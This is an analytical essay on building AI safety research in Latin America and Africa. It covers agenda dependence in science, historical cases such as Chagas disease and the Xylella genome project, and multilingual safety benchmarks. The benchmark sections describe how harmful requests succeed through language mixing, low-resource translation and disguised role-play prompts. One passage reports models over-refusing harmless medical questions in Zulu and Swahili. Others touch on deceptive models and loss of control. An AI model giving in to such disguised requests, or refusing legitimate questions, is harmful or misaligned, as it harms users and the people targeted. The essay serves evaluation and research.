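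The terms of OpenAI for Chile are still open because a joint team has yet to agree on a work plan. Chile's science ministry, which signed the agreement, could ask for $500,000 a year in free model use for Chilean universities, enough for a thousand tests at $500 each. Providing this would cost OpenAI less than the list price. To keep OpenAI from deciding who tests its models, a Chilean committee would have to choose the projects, as one does for Chile's share of time at several observatories.

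### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now do a good deal of research work, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests how much they can help. But Anthropic has far more processors than any university in Argentina, so a small group is unlikely to gain as much.

AI agents that write experiment code could save a student in Buenos Aires weeks of work. But the student could then run far more experiments, and each one costs money. One $300 experiment a month comes to $1,800 over a six-month AISAR scholarship. One a week comes to $7,800, excluding the cost of the agent, and would use up most of the first grant's non-stipend budget per scholar.

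Choosing the right experiment therefore matters more. An agent can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but $1,800 pays for only six of them. The agent can also rank its proposals, but a student who cannot tell a good experiment from a bad one will not know whether to trust the ranking.

A group could test an agent's judgement using experiments the group has already run but not published. The agent would see only the plans and pick those most worth running, and the group would compare its picks with the results. Models change quickly, so the group would need to repeat the test with each new model.

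Agents are most obviously useful for work that groups like BAISH already have people to do. BAISH has plenty of students who can write code but few senior people. Agents will save its volunteers some time but also produce more results for those few senior people to check. A group with $10,000 for computing might do better to spend $3,000 on a month of an experienced researcher's time and have that person decide which experiments to run with the rest.

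## Who chooses the research questions

If a group in Buenos Aires hires an experienced researcher to pick its experiments, that person will probably have learned in Berkeley or London which experiments are worth running. This may be what the group needs, but it may also produce agenda dependence, in which people abroad in effect choose the questions. Scholars in Argentina, Benin and Singapore have written about the problem since the 1960s and disagree about its causes and remedies.

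### Four accounts of dependence

The idea comes from economics. In 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries selling raw materials fall behind because their exports buy fewer and fewer manufactured goods. Later dependency theorists held that rich countries had grown partly at the expense of poor ones, so poor countries could not just follow the same path a few decades later. *Constructivist Paradoxes Part 2* (Kreimer, 2022) recounts how Latin American critics soon made a similar case about science. Their view conflicts with Basalla's three stages.

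After 1955, the Argentine mathematician Oscar Varsavsky belonged to the group, with Manuel Sadosky and Rolando García, that modernised the University of Buenos Aires. According to Rivera (2004), the group favoured taking American foundation grants and sending graduates abroad, and critics increasingly thought that this encouraged cultural colonialism. Varsavsky himself had become a critic by 1969.

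In *Ciencia, política y cientificismo*, Varsavsky describes a graduate who goes north to do research. A well-known team there supplies the equipment, a small piece of its own problem and an idea of the result to expect. The graduate publishes, comes home and carries on with something similar without being told to, because the people who will judge the next paper or grant application work on it too. Varsavsky compared scientists who pick a fashionable subject and call this freedom of research to readers who choose among half a dozen newspapers and call it freedom of the press. He also blamed foundations, which have to show results and so prefer teams that already have some. He wrote that Argentina's own research council did the same, which suggests that replacing foreign money with public money would not be enough.

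His remedy was for scientists to study how to replace the whole social system. He suspected that even research on fisheries or industrial processes mostly served the existing one, though he admitted that he had no systematic data, only twenty years' experience. He gave carbohydrate metabolism as an example of a subject that should not absorb all of Argentina's effort, but a year later Luis Leloir won the Nobel Prize for his work on it in Buenos Aires.

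In *Recherche et extraversion*, Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, judges research by whom it is for, and calls it extraverted when it serves needs elsewhere. Colonial Benin exported palm oil and imported soap that French factories had made from it. In the same way, it exported observations about its land and imported French geography textbooks based on them. Studying only local matters does not necessarily avoid this, because an African scholar who supplies cases for theories built by Europeans is just a well-educated informant.

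Hountondji (2008) writes in *Knowledge of Africa, Knowledge by Africans* that African scholars have too often held "vertical" discussions with colleagues in the North instead of "horizontal" ones with other Africans. He recommends the example of German scholars of Africa, who argue mainly with one another, in German, about questions that matter to them. Foreigners translate the results when they find them useful.

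The sociologist Syed Farid Alatas, then at the National University of Singapore, describes a division of labour in the social sciences in which scholars in the leading countries build theories and compare societies, while scholars elsewhere mostly collect evidence about their own. In *Intellectual and Structural Challenges to Academic Dependency*, Alatas (2008) lists six things on which scholars in poorer countries may depend: foreign ideas, the media that carry them, educational technology, aid for research and teaching, investment in education, and foreign demand for their skills. His father, Syed Hussein Alatas, used the term "captive mind" for a scholar so used to imitation that original questions no longer occur to them.

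The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka has dismissed such theories, treating inequality among scholars as a reflection of wider global divisions. A 2011 reply in the sociology magazine Global Dialogue argues that those divisions don't fully explain academic dependency. Alatas's example of Japan supports the reply, because Japan is rich but has had little influence on social science elsewhere.

Pablo Kreimer, an Argentine sociologist, uses the term "subordinate integration" to describe the position of elite researchers who are full, active members of international networks that others control. European project leaders invite Latin Americans because they need access to southern skies, the Amazon or clinical trials that would be hard to run in Europe. The Europeans usually keep control of the topic, the theory and any practical applications. In *La recherche en Argentine*, Kreimer adds that Latin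 Americans once had a little room to negotiate, but since the late twentieth century have faced something closer to a take-it-or-leave-it contract. The African scientists who gained American contacts from AITRP returnees fit this pattern, because they joined more international projects but did not lead more of them.

If a Brazilian team wrote a safety test in Portuguese using a method from California, Varsavsky would suspect the team of following a fashion. Hountondji would ask whether Brazilians or Californians most wanted the answer, and Alatas would ask whether the team had its own ideas about what safety means. Kreimer would want to know who controlled the data and wrote the conclusions. The team can address Kreimer's concern before the project starts by getting the terms in writing, but the other concerns would take years to settle.

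### Chagas disease in Argentina

Chagas disease is a useful test of these ideas, because the problem was local and the science was excellent. The parasite *Trypanosoma cruzi* causes the disease, which can damage the heart years after infection. It spreads through an insect that nests in the walls and roofs of mud-and-straw houses. Kreimer and Zabala (2006), in *¿Qué conocimiento y para quién?*, put the number of infected Argentines at about 2.5 million, but warned that nobody had up-to-date figures.

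Doctors did most of the early research on Chagas disease in Argentina. From 1929 Salvador Mazza ran a mission in the northern province of Jujuy, and by 1939 the mission had reported 1,232 cases. In the 1950s, surveys that combined infection tests with electrocardiograms raised the estimate to hundreds of thousands, and the government began spraying houses with insecticide.

From the 1970s, biologists became the main researchers on Chagas disease. The leading molecular biology groups grew out of Leloir's institute, and many of their members had trained abroad. They found the parasite a good model for general questions, such as how cells attach sugars to proteins. In 1994, a World Health Organization programme launched a project to sequence the parasite's genome with about twenty laboratories, nine of them in Brazil and three in Argentina. Kreimer and Zabala sorted the 830 papers on Chagas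 that scientists in Argentina published between 1995 and 2005 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index.

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The parasite | 415 | 50% |
| Patients | 191 | 23% |
| The insect | 183 | 22% |
| Epidemiology | 33 | 4% |
| Other | 8 | 1% |

Even the papers on patients were mostly about basic biology, with very little clinical research. At the end of the period doctors still had the same two drugs, benznidazole and nifurtimox, and the research had produced no vaccine. The groups had good links with American and European laboratories but few with one another, and were rivals or at best indifferent to each other.

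Kreimer and Zabala attribute much of this failure to subordinate integration, but their paper counts cannot show that it was the cause. Much of the failure might have happened whoever chose the questions. Chemists need to understand the parasite before they design a drug to kill it, richer countries had not found a better drug either, and pharmaceutical companies saw no profit in patients who could not pay.

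Two calls for proposals from the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, an organisation in Geneva, give better evidence. The initiative offered money to develop treatments for Chagas and two other diseases. Only one of the roughly 50 proposals it received came from a Latin American research laboratory, in Venezuela, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Kreimer and Zabala found no Argentine group that both had the skills to develop a drug and intended to do so.

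Less prestigious work did more for patients. In the 1990s, researchers in northern Argentina tested benznidazole on schoolchildren infected with the Chagas parasite and found that it worked. American regulators relied partly on that trial when they approved the drug for children in 2017.

Marilia Coutinho, whom Kreimer and Zabala quote, called the molecular research a success in 1999 because scientists abroad widely recognised its importance. Her view has considerable merit. Kreimer and Zabala accept that international projects brought money and equipment that the groups could hardly have obtained otherwise. Anyone looking for a drug can use the genome, and someone trained on the parasite can apply the same methods to another disease.

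Outside scrutiny also corrects mistakes. Carlos Chagas, the Brazilian doctor who discovered Chagas disease in 1909, thought it caused goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Rudolf Kraus, who directed a laboratory in Buenos Aires, showed that parts of northern Argentina had the parasite but no goitre. Kraus was right about the goitre, but officials and scientists then gradually lost interest in the disease itself, and more than a decade passed before Salvador Mazza and others showed how common it was.

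In *Chagas Disease in Argentina*, Kreimer and Zabala (2007) reject the idea that promoting science is enough to solve social problems. AI safety research could easily fall short in the same way. If a student in Córdoba finds that a bank's chatbot reveals customers' details when asked in slang, somebody still has to persuade the bank to fix it. A funder could pay for that work as well as for the research.

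### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The sharpest dispute about AI research agendas is over the focus on catastrophic risk. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that focusing on AI that might someday threaten humanity takes attention, money and legitimacy away from work on systems that already harm people. They also think this focus reflects the outlook of Silicon Valley. On this view, a student in Recife who spends a year researching superintelligence is working on other people's concerns.

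The argument depends on whether worry about existential risk competes with worry about immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophes but no less about immediate harms. That is good evidence about public opinion in two rich countries, but we can infer little from it about how governments and foundations divide their budgets.

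In Latin America, funding for work on catastrophic risk does not seem to have taken much money from other research. The three largest known grants total about $1 million. They came from a funder that supports this field because of catastrophic risk and might not otherwise have spent the money on present harms, such as those from credit scoring in Brazil. Present harms also dominate the region's laws. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work found no AI law or bill with a provision on loss of control. Competition for researchers is more plausible, because a country with a few dozen people who can test a language model has to choose what they test.

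Two African proposals differ from Gebru and Torres's position in that they would widen AI safety without asking anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) includes ethical, economic and environmental harms in the field alongside existential ones. Its examples include altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and voice cloning in mobile-money fraud. Its passage on loss of control is mostly about armed groups that might hijack military AI, a danger that few people in Berkeley study.

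Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured had any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose a plan that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first and includes tests in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, a continental safety institute and a yearly forum.

Liz Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and where. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still help to run a welfare office that allows no appeals. Orembo accepts that deception and biological weapons deserve serious attention, but she objects that safety rules written in rich countries assume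 working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press. Publishing a model's faults does little good where nobody can force the owner to correct them.

Some of the harms Orembo lists could belong to either group. She cites a United Nations scientific panel's report that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Anyone who spoke the language could have found that error before release, so an evaluator can deal with it by testing the model. Testing a model won't reveal that a welfare office ignores complaints. Finding that out takes a lawyer or a social scientist, so a group of only programmers would miss it.

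### Whether loss of control is a local problem

If an AI system escaped human control, its effects would cross borders, and countries that had built no advanced AI could not opt out of them. Poorer countries might also have weaker defences. Cecil Abungu, who founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, took this side in a 2024 paper with four colleagues, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. Abungu is also one of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda, so at least one person holds both positions.

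Every country has a reason to want research on a shared danger, but not necessarily to pay for it. Argentina has about 0.6% of the world's people. If a project in Buenos Aires makes loss of control of AI less likely, more than 99% of the people it protects live elsewhere, whereas almost all the benefits of fixing an Argentine credit-scoring system stay in Argentina. A ministry that counted only its own citizens would prefer the first project only if it did about 170 times as much good in total. A project that reduces a danger to everyone could do that much good, but this would be very hard to show for one small research group. A foreign donor who cares equally about people everywhere would not discount the benefits outside Argentina.

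Governments also gain expert advisers from this research, a benefit they do not have to share with other countries. A minister deciding whether AI agents may run part of the electricity grid needs advisers who can tell a serious warning from a weak one. People who have worked on loss of control are more likely to be able to do that, and they are more useful to an Argentine minister if they are in Buenos Aires than if they are in London.

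One person in the region who has studied the options for young Chileans entering AI safety thinks that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union, and that people who prefer local projects seldom make a strong case for their impact. This may well be right for a student choosing a first job, but it offers little help to someone who cannot get a visa.

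### Fitting in, building in parallel and reshaping

In June 2026 the Brazilian researcher who mapped the region sorted its safety work into three approaches. The first is to fit in by joining laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in the North and contributing to their research. The second is to build in parallel to give the region its own models and computing power, as the makers of Latam-GPT are trying to do. The third, which the researcher prefers, is to reshape foreign methods into something that serves the region and changes the field elsewhere.

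In the 1920s, the poet Oswald de Andrade and other Brazilian modernists wanted to devour foreign culture and make something new from it instead of copying or refusing it. They called this kind of reshaping *antropofagia*, or cannibalism. The researcher's main example of reshaping is the test from Goiás, which applies foreign red-teaming methods to Portuguese and to Brazilian minority groups. Peru's high-altitude physiologists did something similar a century ago when they took up a question from British scientists and overturned the answer those scientists had given.

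The approaches overlap in practice. BAISH members who take a fellowship abroad may come back and adapt what they learned. Latam-GPT has received money from Amazon's cloud computing division as well as from CAF, a regional development bank, so building in parallel can still involve American help.

Part of the case for reshaping also conflicts with Hountondji's argument. The researcher values Brazilian tests partly because frontier developers need the results, and by Hountondji's standard that is still research for somebody else. This would matter if local needs differed from those of the developers. For example, large AI companies might have no interest in a fault in a clinic's Guaraní chatbot because so few paying customers speak the language, so a team that studied it anyway would be setting its own agenda.

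The same researcher sees gradual disempowerment as common ground between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about sovereignty. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described the idea in 2025. Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. As AI does more of the work, that need shrinks, and people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Latin Americans who study dependency know a similar process, in which a country relies on foreign technology until leaving becomes too expensive and its government loses real choices.

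The two concerns overlap less in their remedies. If a Chilean ministry replaced an American model with Latam-GPT, it would depend less on a foreign company. But if either model did the officials' work, citizens would lose the same human contacts inside the state. A national model can therefore reduce dependence on foreigners without reducing disempowerment, and may even speed it up.

A study of OpenAI for Chile could measure whether officials are losing the ability to run the science ministry without AI tools, and whether the ministry is becoming tied to one company. Before the ministry gets any AI tools, researchers in Santiago could record how long officials take to handle a sample of cases and how often they can explain their decisions. A year later, the researchers could ask the officials to handle a similar sample without the tools, and estimate what it would cost the ministry to change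 supplier.

### Signs of dependence

Outsiders can look for agenda dependence by checking who leads the papers, who writes the calls for proposals, how narrow those calls are, and whether a group changes its subject when it changes its funder. The Chagas study suggests also checking whether local groups work with one another and whether anyone nearby uses the results.

| Programme | Who does the research | Who sets the subject | Known money |
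|---|---|---|---|
| BAISH's papers | Members, some with established co-authors abroad | Apparently the members and their mentors | Small grants and directors' donations |
| AISAR | Scholars in Buenos Aires, with mentors | Not published | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2026 hackathon | Local teams | The teams, within Apart's four broad themes | Apart, for prizes and judging |
| Cape Town fellowship | Fellows, with mostly foreign mentors | Cooperative AI Foundation, for the overall field | Cooperative AI Foundation |
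| CONICET fellowship on safer AI | A doctoral student with an Argentine supervisor | Apparently the supervisor and student | Argentine state |
| Latam-GPT | CENIA and its partners | CENIA and its partners | CAF and Amazon, among others |

Buenos Aires does fairly well on research leadership. Eitan Sprejer, for example, led the test of feature steering. The subjects are less distinctive, and a group in Berkeley could have chosen any of them. BAISH members have worked on monitoring models' written reasoning, using debates between AI systems to help people supervise them, and improving tests of whether models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

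That does not prove dependence, because a method for catching a deceptive model is as useful in Argentina as in California, and an Argentine who thought carefully about the problem might choose to work on it without any foreign influence. It would be more worrying if members chose a subject mainly to improve their chances of winning a fellowship.

At the 2023 hackathon in Santiago, most teams chose one of two problems from an international prize competition over the other problems available, which is a little evidence that foreign prestige affects which problems teams choose. Apart's broad themes in 2026 gave teams more choice, and a team in Bogotá studied drone attacks in Colombia, a subject that a foreign funder would probably not have suggested.

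Nobody can yet say whether research topics change with the funder, because most of the known philanthropic money has come from one source. It also seems that nobody has counted the papers co-written by people from two Latin American safety groups, though a student could do that in a few days.

AISAR could run a better test with its next group of scholars. Each scholar would write down the question they most wanted to study before seeing a list of mentors. At the end, two reviewers would rate both these questions and the ones the scholars had studied for quality and usefulness in Argentina, without knowing which were which. If the final questions were better, the mentors had probably helped. If they were no better but closer to the mentors' own papers, AISAR would have some of the evidence that Varsavsky lacked.

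## Safety testing in local languages and settings

Researchers can avoid copying a hub's questions by choosing a problem that matters locally and that nobody abroad is working on. Geneticists in São Paulo did this in 1997 with a disease of orange trees. Some AI safety researchers hope to do the same by testing models in Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili.

### The orange genome

Few Brazilians worked in molecular genetics in 1997. José Fernando Perez, scientific director of São Paulo's research foundation FAPESP, feared that the state was falling behind. The biologist Fernando Reinach suggested that many laboratories sequence one organism together, each reading part of its DNA. According to *Boost for Brazilian science* (Andrade, 2017), they wanted a genome big enough to occupy many researchers but small enough to finish, and a project that would not compete with work abroad.

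Their first candidate was a bacterium used in mining. Then Fundecitrus, the citrus growers' fund, offered to join if they chose *Xylella fastidiosa*, which blocks the vessels that carry water through orange trees. It had infected 34% of the state's orange groves, according to *Os filhos de Xylella* (Tunes, 2025), and cost Brazil more than $100 million a year, according to *Computational Biology in Brazil*. No Brazilian group could grow the bacterium, so a French laboratory supplied it.

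FAPESP spent $12 million, then a record for a Brazilian science project. The growers added $400,000 according to Andrade, or $650,000 according to Tunes. Three European scientists chose 35 laboratories from 70 applicants. Each laboratory got a sequencing machine, chemicals and technical help, and two experienced laboratories trained the rest. Foreign advisers recommended hiring a European to handle the data, but two researchers at the University of Campinas said they could do it, and they did. The team finished in about two years. In July 2000 *Nature* put the result, the first genome of a plant pathogen, on its cover.

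The cost comes to about $65,000 for each of the 191 researchers. Much of what they built has lasted. FAPESP had funded 262 more genomics projects by November 2025. The federal government copied the network in 25 laboratories across the country (Toledo, 2022, *How the FAPESP Genome Project advanced genomics and molecular biology*), and São Paulo's virologists set up a similar one. American agencies and grape growers paid for work on a strain that attacks Californian vines, according to the journalist Katie Mantell. Some of the researchers founded a company, Alellyx, and in 2008 Monsanto bought it and another Brazilian firm for a total of $290 million.

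*The past, present and future of genomics and bioinformatics* (Rocha, Massarani and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 1,200 researchers and students worked in the field in Brazil by 2020. Many of those surveyed worried about money for equipment and training. Brazilians sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two days of the country's first confirmed case. But they could not afford to sequence enough samples to spot the gamma variant, which may have emerged in Manaus, and scientists in Japan found it instead.

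Much of this history comes from FAPESP's own publications and from people who took part. Brazil would surely have developed some genomics without the project, but the choice of subject helped. Studying a disease of orange trees brought in the growers, whereas Argentina's Chagas researchers had no comparable partner. The work also taught skills useful for any organism. Perez later said that the project was less about *Xylella* than about building capacity.

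### Why safety training can fail in another language

A language model learns from text in many languages, but developers use mainly English examples to train it to refuse harmful requests. The model may therefore answer a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines why models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether it has registered a request as harmful. In low-resource languages, this signal was usually still detectable but weaker, and the model often answered anyway. Strengthening the signal artificially restored the refusals, so the model had apparently detected the harm but not acted on it.

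Many people also mix languages within a sentence, as Hindi speakers do with English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews tests in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and 69% when languages were mixed. The model seems to give less weight to words that signal danger when they appear in mixed language. Correcting for this recovered about 80% of the lost safety without full retraining.

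Banerjee and colleagues report that when researchers corrected a model's facts in English, the corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company that fixes a dangerous error about a medicine in English could therefore leave it in place for Tamil speakers.

Separate filters that screen requests have a similar weakness. For *Going PLACES* (2026), local testers in the Global South wrote mixed-language prompts for image generators. One filter passed 2.13% of these prompts in the original but flagged their English translations. The filter flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in any language, so more than a fifth of those it flagged in English got through in the original.

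### Whether the gap persists in the newest models

*Minionese* (2026) recounts the most frequently quoted figure, a 2024 finding that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in widely used ones. More recent results vary widely between models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the average rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages runs from about 1% for the best open model to 37% for the worst. The best result suggests that developers can close most of the gap if they want to.

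*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in 78 low-resource languages. Each model gave unsafe answers to translated versions of requests it had handled safely in English, at rates from 21.9% to 44.4% depending on the model.

These numbers can make a model look less safe in Quechua than in English when it is equally safe in both. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests at random, whatever the language. Among the requests it refused in English, it would still answer 30% in Quechua. Because the measure includes only requests that got a safe answer in English, it leaves out cases where only the English answer was unsafe. Poor translations also distorted the results, but Migone still found differences between models after allowing for this.

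Safety guardrails are often weaker in English than in low-resource languages. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 versions and settings of closed models, and found that 22 of the 61 were more vulnerable in English. Some of the most extreme results came from bad translations, which native speakers identified.

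Companies' own tests suggest that the best models now do well in major languages. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported harmless responses to about 98% of plainly harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The result is not direct evidence about Spanish, Portuguese or any indigenous language of the Americas. The model is also several releases old.

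Models can also err by refusing harmless questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 medical questions per language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused eight in Zulu, six in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused almost none in any language, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

This evidence does not support assuming that a frontier model is less safe in Portuguese than in English. A safety gap probably remains for languages with few speakers online and for some kinds of speech that mix languages. It certainly remains in many open-weight models, which hospitals and ministries in poorer countries may choose because they are cheap to run.

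### MiJaBench

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known Brazilian safety test, which examined whether models protect all minorities equally. The researchers work at the Federal University of Goiás, and a programme of Brazil's science ministry funded at least part of the work.

The study began with existing collections of hateful statements, with 2,000 for each target group. The collections covered 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, or 16 distinct groups in total. The Portuguese statements were not translations, because expressions of prejudice often lose their meaning in another culture. For example, an American insult about watermelons means nothing in Brazil.

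The team then placed each statement in one of thousands of invented settings, such as a historical scene or a workplace, and applied one of four general ways of disguising a harmful request. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, combined these parts into a prompt asking for hateful content. After discarding 39 faulty prompts, the team had 43,961.

Fourteen models answered every prompt, producing 615,454 responses. Twelve were open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other two were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three AI judges voted on whether each response contained what the prompt asked for. Three bilingual people labelled 2,112 responses by hand, and the judges' majority verdict matched their labels 90.5% of the time.

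Brito and colleagues define a model's defence rate as the share of prompts it resisted. Within a single model, this rate varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on which group the prompt attacked. The table shows the average pattern for groups tested in both languages.

| Group attacked | English: points above or below average | Portuguese: points above or below average |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
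| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The gap between the best-protected and worst-protected groups was about 20 points in English and nine in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learned the priorities of American public debate from English text and apply them less strongly in Portuguese. The test was not designed to show whether models are less safe overall in Portuguese, since the source texts and some of the groups differ between the two languages.

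Larger models in the same family generally resisted more prompts, but their resistance varied more by the group attacked. The Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters resisted only 2% of the English prompts, so all groups had about equally little protection. The version with 32 billion parameters resisted 16%, including 31% of those attacking Black people but only 7% or 8% of those attacking people with mental or physical disabilities. Size was not the only factor, since a Llama model with one billion parameters resisted 36%, more than GPT-4o mini's 28%.

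Brito and colleagues then retrained that small Llama model to prefer refusals over its own hateful answers. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data, yet the model's defence rate on those prompts rose from 32% to 73%. This matters for alignment because it suggests that a model can learn a general rule from examples about other groups.

The model may also have learned to refuse too much. The test has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every question about minorities would get a perfect score. The hateful statements also differ from group to group. If those about disabled people were subtler, models would miss more of them even if they were no more biased against disabled people than against other groups. Rewriting the same statements for several groups would help to distinguish bias from differences in subtlety.

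### SESGO

A Colombian test provides better evidence that local knowledge helps researchers find things that translated tests miss. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) has 4,156 questions in Spanish about gender, race, class and migrants. The team, mostly at the University of the Andes in Bogotá, built many of the questions around popular sayings that express a prejudice. They drew the questions about migrants from hostile social media posts, which often target Venezuelans. They adapted about 40% of the questions from BBQ, an American test.

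Each question describes two people and asks which of them did something good or bad. In the ambiguous version nothing in the text settles the matter, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. A second version adds the missing facts. Robles and colleagues score each model by

bias score = √((1 − accuracy)² + (difference)²)

where the difference is the share of answers that wrongly follow the stereotype minus the share that wrongly go against it. A perfect model scores zero. For example, Llama 3.1 Instruct got 44.9% of the ambiguous BBQ questions right in Spanish, and the difference was 0.158, so its score was √(0.551² + 0.158²), or 0.57. Nearly all of that came from plain error, so a high score shows that a model jumps to conclusions but not necessarily that it is prejudiced.

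The first two columns of figures below cover the BBQ questions, which exist in both languages. The last two give the size of the bias scores on the full Spanish test, regardless of direction. All figures are for ambiguous questions.

| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Spanish | Highest score for gender, race or class | Score for migrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.5% | 97.6% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
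| GPT-4o mini | 93.8% | 97.0% | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 98.0% | 95.8% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.9% | 83.3% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1, safeguards removed | 71.1% | 52.3% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 64.8% | 44.9% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Language alone made little difference to the stronger models. Two of them did slightly better in Spanish, as did all six models when the questions included the missing facts. Robles and colleagues conclude that bias protections developed in English do not transfer well to Spanish, but that is a stronger claim than these figures support.

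GPT-4o mini looked almost unbiased on gender, race and class, but did badly on the questions about migrants. BBQ's nationality questions deal with American stereotypes of Asians and Middle Easterners, so the Colombian researchers could not use them. A hub team that translated BBQ into perfect Spanish would have missed the largest problem in the table. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek made errors against locals more often than against migrants.

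### Could the laboratories do this themselves?

A company in San Francisco can hire Spanish speakers without leaving the city. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company already uses workers from data platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In June 2026, the Korean telecoms company KT presented a test with 5,500 cases from ten countries, based on research that Microsoft published. *XL-SafetyBench mide el sesgo cultural de la IA* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the researchers ran the test on 37 models and found that resistance to misuse was not associated with cultural awareness. Koyejo, who works at Stanford, had native speakers check translations.

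AI is also making language skills easier to obtain. A model wrote the final prompts for MiJaBench, and its Portuguese source texts came from a synthetic collection, *ToxSyn-PT* (2025). The people in Goiás mainly decided which groups to include and checked whether the results made sense.

A company's decisions about what to test still matter, because the speakers it hires usually test what it asks them to. In August 2025 Anthropic ran its basic safety tests of Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. It could easily have afforded to test other languages, but they were not a priority in this abridged evaluation. An outside group can prioritize those languages and publish results that the company would rather not see.

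People who know how a place works are also harder to hire than people who speak its language fluently. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test covering 11 cultures in which models passed standard checks for offensive language, but local reviewers judged some of the same answers insulting or harmful. A translator in California may speak flawless Spanish without knowing which rumours about Venezuelans are currently spreading in Lima.

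Working in Latin America helps most with testing in languages such as Guaraní and Quechua, whose speakers are harder to find elsewhere than good Spanish and Portuguese speakers. But the region's AI safety groups are weakest in these languages, and a group of computer scientists in Buenos Aires may have no more speakers of them than a group in London. Asunción or Cusco would be a better base for that work, or the group could pay speakers there as partners who help choose what to test.

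Nobody appears to have compared local and hub testers directly. A funder could give a team in Asunción and a team in San Francisco the same model, $20,000 and a month, and let the San Francisco team hire any translators it wanted. Reviewers who did not know which team had found each fault would then judge how serious it was. If the San Francisco team found nearly everything the Asunción team did, the case for local testing would rest on local testers' independence rather than their skill.

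### How fast the tests age

Brito and colleagues published their results in January 2026, but the two closed models they tested were already about a year old or older. SESGO covers the same two models and four others of about the same age. Neither study is evidence about the models people use in December 2026.

Repeating the tests is cheap, however. At the rates used earlier for paid access, running all of MiJaBench on one new model would cost about $1,100, plus the cost of judging the answers. SESGO would cost about $100 even if the model wrote 1,000 tokens per question, and each answer is only a choice between three options. A group could run both tests on every major release, and on Latam-GPT, for less than a few conference trips would cost. A series of results would be more useful than a single paper, although journals and conferences seldom reward reruns.

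Once a test is published, developers can train on its questions. Brito and colleagues released all of their questions, which helps anyone trying to fix the problem but makes future scores harder to trust. Keeping a few thousand questions private would let a group check whether a model scores better because it is safer or because it was trained on the published questions.

The testing methods people learn should stay useful for longer than the specific questions. Someone who can check an AI judge against human reviewers, or notice that a translation has spoiled a comparison, will be able to use that skill on the next model.

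### Whether it leads away from alignment

If Brazilians test models in Portuguese while people in Berkeley study how to keep control of them, Brazil's safety community will depend on others for work on the most important questions. Alatas described the same division of labour in the social sciences. Most of the tests in this section measure whether a model produces offensive or dangerous text on request, so a model could pass them all and still deceive its developers.

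The *Xylella* genome project suggests that researchers who work on a local problem can later move to other subjects. Marco Antonio Zago, a blood specialist, thought it odd to be asked to work on a bacterium that attacks oranges. One of his doctoral students persuaded him that his laboratory would learn the technique, and the laboratory went straight on to a project on cancer genes. Anamaria Camargo, who worked out how to close the last gap in the genome, also went into cancer research.

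They could switch because sequencing a tumour and sequencing a bacterium take much the same skills. Writing questions about Brazilian stereotypes prepares a researcher less well for studying deceptive models. If a young researcher does nothing else for three years, foreign teams may invite them only to supply Portuguese examples.

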